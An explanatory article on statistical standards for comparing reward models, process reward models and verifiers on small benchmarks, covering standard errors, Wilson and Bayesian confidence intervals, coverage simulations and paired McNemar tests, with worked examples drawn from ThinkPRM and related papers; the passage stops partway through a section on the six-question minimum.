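# Statistical standards for comparing reward models and reasoning methods on small test sets

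## How reward models and verifiers are compared, and why the test sets are small

A reward model scores an answer, and the score is meant to reflect the answer's quality or people's preference for it. A verifier judges only whether a solution is correct. Some verifiers are language models, and others are ordinary programs, such as a script that runs code against test cases. Developers use reward models and verifiers both to train language models and to select answers from the trained model. The model writes several solutions, the verifier scores them, and the user sees the one with the best score. A better verifier then raises accuracy without any change to the model that writes the solutions.

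Research groups often publish new verifiers, and each paper has to show that its method beats earlier ones. The lead is commonly a few percentage points on a test of roughly 30 to 500 questions. On a 30-question test, a lead of about three points is a single question. How much a reader can trust such a lead depends mostly on statistics, but also on how the tests work.

Many of the disputed comparisons concern process reward models (PRMs), which judge each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. A discriminative PRM gives each step a numerical score, while a generative PRM writes a critique before giving its verdict. Researchers often compare both with a cheaper alternative called "LLM-as-a-judge", a general language model instructed to check the solution but not specially trained to do so.

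### Two ways to score a verifier

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model or verifier is to compare its judgments with labels. For a reward model, the test is usually a set of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer, and the score is the share of pairs where the model rates that answer higher. For a process reward model (PRM), the test is a set of worked solutions, each labeled with its first wrong step or as having none. ProcessBench, a collection of such solutions to mathematics problems, is commonly used. Its score is an F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions that contain an error and the accuracy on solutions that do not, so a verifier that approves every solution scores zero.

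Researchers can evaluate a verifier indirectly by checking the answers it selects. In best-of-N, a language model (the generator) samples N candidate solutions to a question, and the verifier scores each one. The researcher checks the top-scoring candidate against the known answer and reports the share of questions answered correctly. A common variant adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The usual baseline is a majority vote, which needs no verifier.

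Verifiers can also score unfinished solutions. In beam search, the verifier scores partial solutions after every step, and the search drops the weak ones before the generator continues. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats beam search and best-of-N as two ends of one scale. Its algorithm calls the verifier once every *g* steps, which gives beam search when *g* = 1 and best-of-N when *g* is the length of a full solution.

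A best-of-N or beam search score depends on the generator, the verifier and the number of candidates. Only questions with both correct and incorrect candidates can distinguish one verifier from another, because when the candidates are all correct or all incorrect, the choice of verifier doesn't change the result. This also makes the score's uncertainty harder to estimate.

### ThinkPRM as an example

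In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) describe ThinkPRM, a generative PRM. They wanted to train a good step-by-step verifier with very little labelled data. They had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, a large set of human step labels. They then fine-tuned other models on 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels at every step. These critiques cover about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the full set. The main baseline, DiscPRM, starts from the same base model but trains on all 712,000 labels.

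The evaluation used several test sets, most of them in part:

- From MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the team drew 100 at random, spread over the difficulty levels. Their stated reason was that all 500 would take too much compute.
- From AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, they took the 2024 problems.
- From GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, they took the 86 in physics.
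- From LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they took 200.

For MATH-500 they used one generator for best-of-N and a smaller one for beam search, which is slow. Their "best-of-N" was the variant that adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, except on AIME, where they ranked solutions individually by score because that worked better for every verifier they tried.

The main claims are about the two tests outside mathematics, the only subject ThinkPRM had trained on. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM beat DiscPRM by 8 points on the physics questions and by 4.5 points on the programming problems. They note that DiscPRM's accuracy on physics dropped substantially at 32 candidates per question. The paper plots the accuracies against the number of candidates and gives the gaps in the text. The physics test has 86 questions and the programming test has 200 problems,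 so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. It takes a separate calculation to tell whether leads of that size could be due to chance.

With beam search on the 100 MATH-500 problems, the smaller ThinkPRM led its DiscPRM counterpart by about 5 points, or five problems. With 16 beams, it led the best ready-made PRM by more than 7 points.

The direct tests showed much wider gaps on much larger sets. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, which together have about 2,000 solutions, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM achieved F1 scores of 87.3 and 85.7. The same base model, used as a judge without the fine-tuning, scored 72.8 and 67.8. ThinkPRM's reported 7.2-point lead over LLM-as-a-judge at an equal token budget also comes from a subset of ProcessBench.

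### How large the common test sets are

The value of one question is 100 divided by the number of questions.

| Test set | Content | Questions | One question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | Hard high-school competition mathematics | 30 | 3.33 |
| AMC, common 2023 version | Easier high-school competition mathematics | 40 | 2.50 |
| GPQA-Diamond, physics only | Expert-level multiple choice | 86 | 1.16 |
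| AIME, three years together | As above | 90 | 1.11 |
| MATH-500, ThinkPRM's sample | Competition mathematics at five levels | 100 | 1.00 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert-level science, multiple choice | 198 | 0.51 |
| LiveCodeBench, ThinkPRM's subset | Programming problems | 200 | 0.50 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics at five levels | 500 | 0.20 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench part | Worked solutions with step labels | 1,000 | about 0.1 |
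| ProcessBench, OmniMath part | Worked solutions with step labels | 1,000 | about 0.1 |

The ProcessBench values are approximate because an F1 score does not weigh every solution equally.

A single year of AIME has 30 problems, so one pass through the test can produce only 31 different scores, and two verifiers can differ only by multiples of about 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues used a three-year set of 90 AIME problems together with MATH-500 and reported gains of up to 3.1 points over beam search and 3.6 over best-of-N. A gain of 3.6 points would be 18 questions on MATH-500 and about three on the AIME set. In one of their MATH-500 comparisons, accuracy was about 88% when they called the verifier every third step and about 87.5% when they called it at every step, a difference of two or three questions. Their argument there relied more on the savings in computation, since the sparser schedule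 needed only about a quarter as much.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and seed

Suppose a verifier selects the right answer on 70 of 100 questions. On another 100 questions of the same kind, it might have selected the right answer on 66 or 75. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. For a share *p* of *n* questions, it can be calculated as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Because *n* is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The same 70% score would have a standard error of 8.4 points on 30 questions and about 2 points on 500.

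A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, which gives 61% to 79% in the example. It is only a rough approximation when the test set is very small.

Now suppose a second verifier gets 74 of the same 100 questions right. It succeeds on eight that the first verifier missed and fails on four that the first got right. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two verifiers did not truly differ. If they did not, each of the twelve questions on which they disagree would be equally likely to favor either verifier, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time, so the p-value is 0.39. Equal verifiers would therefore often produce such a gap, but this does not mean that these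 two have a 39% chance of being equal. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap is not significant.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so a new seed gives new candidate solutions and perhaps 72 correct selections where the first run had 70. Seeds also matter in training, where they can set the order of the examples and the starting values of new parts of the network. A measured gap therefore has at least three sources of uncertainty. Question noise arises because the test includes only a sample of the possible questions of its kind. Run noise arises because the same trained model can give different answers when it repeats the test, and training noise arises because the same recipe produces different models with different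 seeds. The standard error in the example covers question noise but leaves out training noise entirely.

The formula also assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a larger supply of "questions of the same kind", but benchmark makers seldom choose them that way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce language model benchmarks and found random sampling in 17.1% of them, and random sampling alone in 7.0%. AIME, one of their examples, is taken without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. A standard error for an AIME score therefore describes uncertainty only about AIME-like problems.

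### Why the sets stay small

Labels are expensive, especially for PRMs. PRM800K has on average about seven step labels per solution, and each requires a labeler who can follow the mathematics. Writing new questions at the level of GPQA-Diamond requires specialists. Using an existing exam avoids most of this cost because the questions and answers are already written. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of benchmarks used human exams or other pre-existing sources, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. An exam has a fixed number of questions, though, and AIME has 30 a year. Pooling several years gives more questions, but the older ones may have been in a model's training data.

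Khalifa and colleagues said they used a sample of 100 problems to limit compute, and a rough calculation supports this. Their verifier's critiques were mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Testing one verifier with one generator on all 500 problems, with 32 candidates for each, would take 16,000 critiques, or about 16 to 80 million tokens. The sample cuts that to a fifth. They also tested a version that averages four or eight critiques per candidate, which takes about four or eight times as many tokens.

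A discriminative PRM uses less compute per call because it generates no text, but a search can require many calls. Chen and colleagues calculate the number of verifier calls per question as the number of partial solutions kept, times the continuations drawn from each, times the number of steps in a solution, divided by *g*. Keeping four partial solutions with four continuations each, over 20 steps and with a check at every step (*g* = 1), takes 320 calls for one question and 160,000 for MATH-500. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more questions, more candidates and more verifiers, and more questions add the least to what readers see in the results table.

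Convention also keeps the test sets small. Researchers need published results to compare a new verifier with, and these exist for AIME and MATH-500, so they use the same sets.

Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-sampled set can represent an ability better than a large, carelessly sampled one, and at lower cost. This is a good reason to choose questions carefully, but it helps little when comparing two verifiers with similar scores, because good coverage does not make up for a standard error of several points.

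### How often papers report uncertainty

In the best available count, from the same review, Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of 445 articles (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445.

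Later authors repeat the figure, sometimes in broader terms. Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported "any statistics". The review's count was slightly narrower, since it covered only statistics used to compare the scored results.

Its sample also differs from the literature on verifiers because it includes only papers that introduce a benchmark. A paper like ThinkPRM's, which introduces a method and tests it on existing benchmarks, would not qualify. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. One main reviewer coded each article, and where two reviewers coded the same articles, their agreement across all the questions was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The percentage could therefore be off by some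 points, and the share among verifier papers could be higher or lower. Even if the share were twice as high, two papers in three would still give readers no way to judge a gap.

Missing error bars do not make a result false. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against taking the 16% figure to mean that all reported differences are noise. It concludes only that many comparisons lack the analysis a strong claim needs. A 4-point gap on 100 questions needs a significance test, while a 15-point gap on 1,000 solutions hardly does.

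Part of the explanation may be that researchers have little help. Arawjo found virtually no guidance on which intervals or tests suit evaluations with fewer than 100 items, because most advice assumes large benchmarks. Two widely used evaluation tools, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, also offered no measure of uncertainty when Arawjo checked, and Arawjo's own earlier tool, ChainForge, draws bar charts without error bars.

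## Confidence intervals for one score on tens or hundreds of questions

Papers that report uncertainty typically use the simplest confidence interval, the Wald interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). It works well on thousands of questions but poorly on 30.

### Deriving the usual interval

Let θ be a system's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it would get right if the test had unlimited questions. On one randomly drawn question, the system scores 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, so its score has variance θ(1 − θ). The variances of independent scores add, so the average over *n* questions has variance θ(1 − θ)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

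The central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title above) states that the average of many independent scores nearly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The measured share *p* therefore lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ in about 95% of tests. Nobody knows θ, so the usual interval puts *p* in its place:

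*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the formula's assumption of random sampling explicit by treating every test's questions as drawn from an infinite, unseen supply. A claim about competition mathematics in general therefore needs an interval for the uncertainty from the choice of questions, while a report of how a verifier did on last year's 30 AIME problems does not.

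The 100 MATH-500 problems in the ThinkPRM paper are a real random sample, which is rare. If the claim is only about the full 500 problems, the confidence interval can be about a tenth narrower because the sample contains a fifth of them.

The formula is also valid only if the questions are independent, and they are not when several share a passage or a source. It applies only to questions scored right or wrong. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used it for fractional scores such as F1, where it tends to give intervals that are too wide. For fractional scores, the standard error should come from the observed variance of the question scores.

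The table gives the half-width of the usual interval, in percentage points.

| Questions | Score of 50% | Score of 80% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A verifier that selects the right answer on 24 of 30 AIME problems scores 80%, with an interval from 65.7% to 94.3%. Even on all of MATH-500, the half-width is about as large as the leads many papers report. An interval for the gap between two systems needs a different calculation, which the next section covers.

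### Where it fails

The weak step is replacing θ with *p*. If a system gets all 30 questions right, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if 30 correct answers proved that the system never fails. The width is also zero when every answer is wrong. When the score is just short of perfect, the interval extends above 100%. For example, 27 correct out of 30 gives an interval of 79.3% to 100.7%. This happens at scores of 27 to 29 on a 30-question test and 12 to 14 on a 15-question test.

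Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from two tests. One is a 20-question test from the software company LangChain, in which models spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. The other is the second AIME paper of 2025, which has 15 problems.

Cutting off an interval at 100% does not fix its coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value. With a true accuracy of 80% and 30 questions, the usual interval contains 80% whenever the system gets between 19 and 27 right. That happens in 94.6% of tests, close to the intended 95%. With a true accuracy of 95%, the system must get between 25 and 29 right, and coverage is only about 78%. This is mainly because the system gets all 30 right in 21% of tests, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true value.

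Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated exact coverages and found that they jump up and down as questions are added, rather than improving steadily. At a true accuracy of 80%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 questions and 92.8% with 98. The paper reports these figures for a true rate of 20%, but they apply equally to 80% because the formula treats right and wrong answers alike. At a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 questions, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. The jumps occur because a test of *n* questions has only *n* + 1 possible scores. A small change in *n* or θ can cause the interval for a fairly common score to just miss θ instead of containing it.

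Brown and colleagues show that textbook rules are unreliable guides to when the usual interval is safe. One common rule requires *n*θ(1 − θ) to be at least 5, or 10 in stricter versions. Forty questions at 50% accuracy satisfy the stricter version, yet the interval's coverage is 91.9%.

### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids the weak step by keeping θ in the standard error. It consists of every value of θ for which the measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the one that this θ would produce. The condition is a quadratic inequality, (*p* − θ)² ≤ *z*²θ(1 − θ)/*n* with *z* = 1.96, and its solution is

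[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 24 correct out of 30, *z*²/*n* is 0.128. The center is (0.8 + 0.064)/1.128 = 0.766, and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.00533 + 0.00107)/1.128 = 0.139, so the interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%. Its center is lower than the score because the formula in effect adds about four questions to the test, half of them answered correctly. The Agresti-Coull method explicitly adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the usual formula, which gives 62.2% to 90.7%.

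The Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities. If *k* answers are correct, the lower limit is the θ at which a system would get *k* or more right only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the θ at which it would get *k* or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Software finds both limits from the Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the range from 0 to 1. With B(*q*; *a*, *b*) as the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies,

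lower limit = B(0.025; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1)

upper limit = B(0.975; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

For 24 correct answers out of 30, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 61.4% to 92.3%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true accuracy, but usually well above that, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless guaranteed coverage is essential.

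A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes what values of θ are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the updated (posterior) distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the 95% interval is

B(0.025; 1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) to B(0.975; 1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

For 24 correct answers out of 30, the posterior is Beta(25, 7) and the 95% credible interval runs from 62.5% to 90.4%. Given the prior and the data, θ lies in this interval with 95% probability, which is how many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval. A common variant, the Jeffreys interval, adds ½ instead of 1 to each count.

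The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. A program draws *n* questions at random from the test's *n* questions, allowing repeats, and computes the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. For 24 correct out of 30, that range is about 63.3% to 93.3%, though the lower end can be 66.7% in some runs because the resampled scores change in steps of one question. If every answer is correct, every resample scores 100% and the interval has zero width.

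| Method | 24 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | 65.7 to 94.3 | 100 to 100 |
| Bootstrap | 63.3 to 93.3 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 62.7 to 90.5 | 88.6 to 100 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 61.4 to 92.3 | 88.4 to 100 |
| Beta posterior | 62.5 to 90.4 | 88.8 to 99.9 |
| Jeffreys | 63.3 to 91.2 | 92.0 to 100 |

### What the simulations found

Researchers can check coverage by simulation, where they set the true accuracy themselves. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They computed intervals by each method and counted how many contained the true accuracy. Repeating the simulation five times with new random seeds changed coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

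Nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula and from the bootstrap both contained the true score less than 95% of the time. At 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller sets. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

In September 2026, Arawjo published a larger set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, an open-source Python package that analyzes small evaluations. For right-or-wrong scores, the simulations used 12 fixed accuracies from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of accuracy and test size. In a second set of trials, the program drew small subsets of real results from large benchmark runs and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true score. The table shows the coverage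 of nominal 95% intervals in percent, with the simulated figure first and the real-data figure second.

| Method | 15 questions | 30 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (Wald) | 69.1 / 84.9 | 80.3 / 90.7 | 87.5 / 92.9 | 91.3 / 94.9 |
| Bootstrap | 69.4 / 85.5 | 79.7 / 90.9 | 87.8 / 93.6 | 91.4 / 95.3 |
| Wilson | 95.6 / 96.1 | 95.9 / 95.6 | 95.2 / 95.8 | 94.6 / 96.2 |
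| Beta posterior | 96.7 / 96.2 | 94.4 / 95.7 | 95.2 / 95.7 | 94.7 / 96.2 |

Both studies find that on small tests the usual interval and the bootstrap are too narrow, while the Wilson and Beta intervals are about right. The size of the shortfall in coverage depends on the accuracies that the researchers chose. Seven of Arawjo's 12 accuracies were at or below 10%, or at or above 90%, where the usual formula does worst. Bowyer and colleagues spread theirs evenly, so their 92.5% coverage at 100 questions is an average over all accuracies. It falls between Arawjo's simulated 91.3% and real-data 94.9%. The usual interval is more reliable for a verifier that scores 70% on 100 questions than for one that scores 97%.

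Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions. This is slightly stricter than the results require for single scores on real data, where bootstrap coverage was close to 95% by 80 questions. But the bootstrap has no advantage over the Wilson interval for a simple share of correct answers, and it did worse on comparisons between two systems, where no version reached 95% coverage even at 100 questions. Miller also considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, because the usual formula already works when there are many questions.

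In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated tests of 10 to 250 items with true rates from 50% to 95%. The usual interval and the basic bootstrap again did worst, while Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson were all adequate.

The researchers recommend different intervals from among the good ones. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or the Beta posterior, but they favor Bayesian methods overall because these also work for scores that are not simple proportions. For F1 scores, for example, their Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Anglin's fix for the bootstrap in that case is to add one imaginary result of each kind before resampling. For a single proportion, Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull because it is simple. Brown and colleagues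 recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 questions and Agresti-Coull for more than 40.

Evalstats uses the Wilson interval for every test of at least 15 questions and reports no statistics for smaller ones. Arawjo chose it over the Jeffreys interval, which scored slightly better, to use non-Bayesian methods where possible. In the least favorable of Arawjo's simulated settings, the Wilson interval's coverage was 90.8%, compared with 81.0% for the uniform-prior Beta interval and 16.6% for the usual interval. The Wilson interval's coverage can still be too low when the true accuracy is very close to 0% or 100%. For example, if a system's true accuracy is 99.5%, the Wilson interval from a 30-question test will contain that value only about 86% of the time.

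There is a sharper disagreement about comparing two systems on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo finds that it deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. The method draws 10,000 random guesses at the two accuracies and their correlation, then weights each guess by how well it fits the data. As the number of questions grows, fewer guesses fit, and eventually a handful determine the result, which is likely why the method deteriorates. The Beta interval for a single score doesn't have this problem because it has an exact formula.

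### How much the choice matters

Bowyer and colleagues argue against relying on the usual interval because it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough for its assumptions to hold, and the alternatives are just as easy to compute. Standard Python libraries include the Wilson interval, and the slowest Bayesian method timed took a fifth of a second. The researchers also tested how much a Bayesian interval depends on its prior. When the true accuracies clustered in a way that the uniform prior did not reflect, the intervals on small tests were too wide, but the problem faded quickly as questions were added.

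Still, the choice of interval makes little difference for most scores. For 24 out of 30, switching from the usual interval to Wilson's moves the lower end by 3 points and the upper end by 4, while both intervals are about 28 points wide. For 80 out of 100, the usual interval is 72.2% to 87.8% and Wilson's is 71.1% to 86.7%. For 400 out of 500, the ends differ by about a quarter of a point. On Arawjo's real data, the average full width was 24.0 points for the usual interval and 24.6 for Wilson's.

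For a score of 80% on 30 questions, even a poor interval is much better than none, since any of these methods would show that the true accuracy could plausibly be 67% or 90%. The exception is a score near 0% or 100%, where the usual interval can be worse than none because it suggests certainty. This exception is common because strong models now score near 100% on many older test sets.

Software now makes confidence intervals easy to compute. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, includes Wilson intervals for accuracy and two kinds of bootstrap. Yet Anglin informally searched psychology articles that reported performance scores for language models and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

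Adding questions can narrow an interval more than changing the formula can. Anglin uses the Agresti-Coull method to calculate how many questions a given half-width requires. At a true accuracy of 80%, a half-width of 10 points takes 61 questions, 5 points takes 245 and 2.5 points takes 983. At a true accuracy of 95%, 93 questions are enough for 5 points. At 80% accuracy, one year of AIME has too few questions for even the 10-point half-width, and MATH-500 has about half the number needed for 2.5 points.

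Treating related answers as independent can also distort an interval more than choosing the wrong formula. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, first computed Wilson intervals as if its trials were independent. Many trials shared a game and a prompt, and accounting for this widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

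## Testing two systems on the same questions, and the smallest gap a test can detect

A paired test compares two systems question by question. Because both systems answer the same questions, uncertainty about how hard those questions happen to be largely cancels out. The systems' separate confidence intervals both include that uncertainty, so comparing the intervals is a poor way to judge the gap between the systems.

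Suppose verifiers A and B each select one answer to each of 100 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| A wrong | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A scores 85% and B scores 80%, a gap of 5 points. The two disagree on 13 questions, which statisticians call discordant.

### Why the same questions help

A test with many easy questions raises both scores and leaves the gap roughly as it was. The variance of the difference shows the effect. Let A and B stand for the two scores on a random question, each 1 or 0. Then

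Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the systems tend to succeed on the same questions. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the share of questions both get right minus the share they would both get right if their successes were unrelated. Here the covariance is 0.76 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.08. The variances are 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 for A and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for B, so the variance of the difference is 0.1275 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.1275.

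If A and B had answered two different sets of 100 questions, the covariance would be zero and the variance 0.2875. The standard error of the gap would be √(0.2875/100), or 5.4 points, and the 95% interval would be the gap plus or minus 10.5 points. With the same questions, the standard error is 3.6 points and the interval is plus or minus 7.0 points. Each system would have to answer about 225 questions to get the same precision from separate sets.

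There is a quicker way to get the same variance. On each question, the difference A − B is 1, −1 or 0, so its average square is the share of discordant questions, *d*. Subtracting the square of the gap, δ, gives

Var(A − B) = *d* − δ² = 0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275

The more often two systems agree, the more precisely a test measures the gap between them. If A's and B's successes were unrelated, the two systems would disagree on about 29 questions instead of 13.

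Pairing also substantially reduces the number of questions needed on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports 40 comparisons among five open language models on four benchmarks. An unpaired analysis would have needed 2.15 times as many questions in the median comparison, and at least 1.33 times as many in every one.

A paired analysis needs both systems' results on each question, which many papers leave out. If two systems score 85 and 80 out of 100, the number of questions that only one of them answered correctly could be as low as 5 or as high as 35.

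### McNemar's test, the sign-flip test and the paired interval

The exact McNemar test is the coin-toss calculation from the first section. It ignores the 87 questions on which A and B had the same result and treats the 13 discordant ones as fair tosses.

1. Count the discordant questions on each side: 9 for A and 4 for B.
2. Find the probability that 13 fair tosses give 4 or fewer heads. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sequences, and 1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715 = 1,093 of them have 4 or fewer, which is a probability of 0.133.
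3. Double it, because a lead for B of the same size would have been just as surprising. The p-value is 0.27.

The sign-flip permutation test starts from the 100 differences, of which nine are +1, four are −1 and the rest are zero. If the two systems are interchangeable on each question, each difference is equally likely to have either sign. The test goes through every combination of signs and counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total of 5. Flipping a zero has no effect, so only the 13 discordant questions matter. Of their 8,192 sign combinations, 2,186 qualify, which again gives a p-value of 0.27. The sign-flip test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test when answers are scored as right or wrong.

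The sign-flip test is more general because it also works for fractional scores, such as averages over several runs. With many nonzero differences, there are too many combinations of signs to list, so a program samples them at random. The Python package described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) lists every combination for up to 12 questions and samples when there are more. A sampled p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of samples.

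The paired interval for the gap is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors. Here that is 5 ± 7.0, or −2 to 12 points, so the data are compatible with anything from B being slightly better to A being much better.

A p-value of 0.27 is therefore no evidence that A and B are equally good. To show that two systems are close, a researcher can choose in advance a gap that would matter and test whether the data exclude it. Lin (2026) did this in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* for a method of choosing which video frames to show a model. On 900 questions, the method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.1. The gain is not significant, but the interval excludes a gain of 5 points. The interval for A and B includes gains of both 5 and 10 points.

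With the same rates on 500 questions, A alone would be right on 45 and B alone on 20. The gap would still be 5 points, but the evidence for a difference would go from weak to strong, with the exact p-value dropping to 0.0026 and the interval narrowing to between 1.9 and 8.1 points.

### Which version of McNemar's test to use

Three other versions of McNemar's test are in common use. The asymptotic version replaces the coin tosses with a normal distribution. With *b* discordant questions favoring A and *c* favoring B, it computes *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*). In the example, *z* is 5/√13 = 1.39 and the p-value is 0.17. A variant with a continuity correction reduces the lead by one before dividing, which gives a p-value of 0.27. The mid-p version starts from the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.18.

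Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test would find a difference where none exists, across 9,595 settings with between 10 and 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do this in at most 5% of cases, and ideally not in far fewer, because an overly conservative test misses real differences.

| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Average with 10 to 30 pairs |
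|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 2.1% |
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 3.5% |

Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test, which was much too conservative, and against the asymptotic test with continuity correction, which was about as conservative. They recommend the mid-p test for general use, or the uncorrected asymptotic test for anyone who can accept a false-positive rate slightly above 5%. In their power calculations, detecting a 15-point difference 80% of the time required an average of 113 pairs with the exact test and 104 with mid-p.

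Yet Chandrahas built these two discouraged versions into evalci, which uses the exact test below 25 discordant questions and the continuity-corrected test above. The exact test's one real advantage is that its false-positive rate cannot exceed 5%. The mid-p version's rate stayed below 5% in every setting that Fagerland and colleagues tried, but it isn't guaranteed to. The exact test's guarantee may justify some loss of power for a published claim that a new verifier is better.

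The choice of statistical test matters less on larger test sets. In simulations with 500 questions, Kotawala found a typical power of 76% for the exact test and 79% for the asymptotic and mid-p tests. The choice can still determine whether a borderline result counts as significant. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark with 10,042 questions, one model led another by 295 discordant questions to 249, which gave a p-value of 0.049 with the asymptotic test and 0.054 with the exact test. These p-values are too close to justify different conclusions about the two models.

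The paired interval also relies on a normal approximation, so it can overstate the evidence for a difference on very small tests. If A alone solves four of 30 AIME problems and B alone solves none, the interval runs from about 1 to 26 points and excludes zero, even though the exact p-value is 0.125.

### The six-question minimum

A two-sided exact McNemar test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level unless one system answers at least six more questions correctly than the other, however many questions the test set contains.

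Suppose A leads by *k* questions and B was never right where A was wrong. Then there are exactly *k* discordant questions, all favoring A, and the p-value is 2 × 0.5*ᵏ*. This is 0.0625 for a lead of five and 0.031 for a lead of six.

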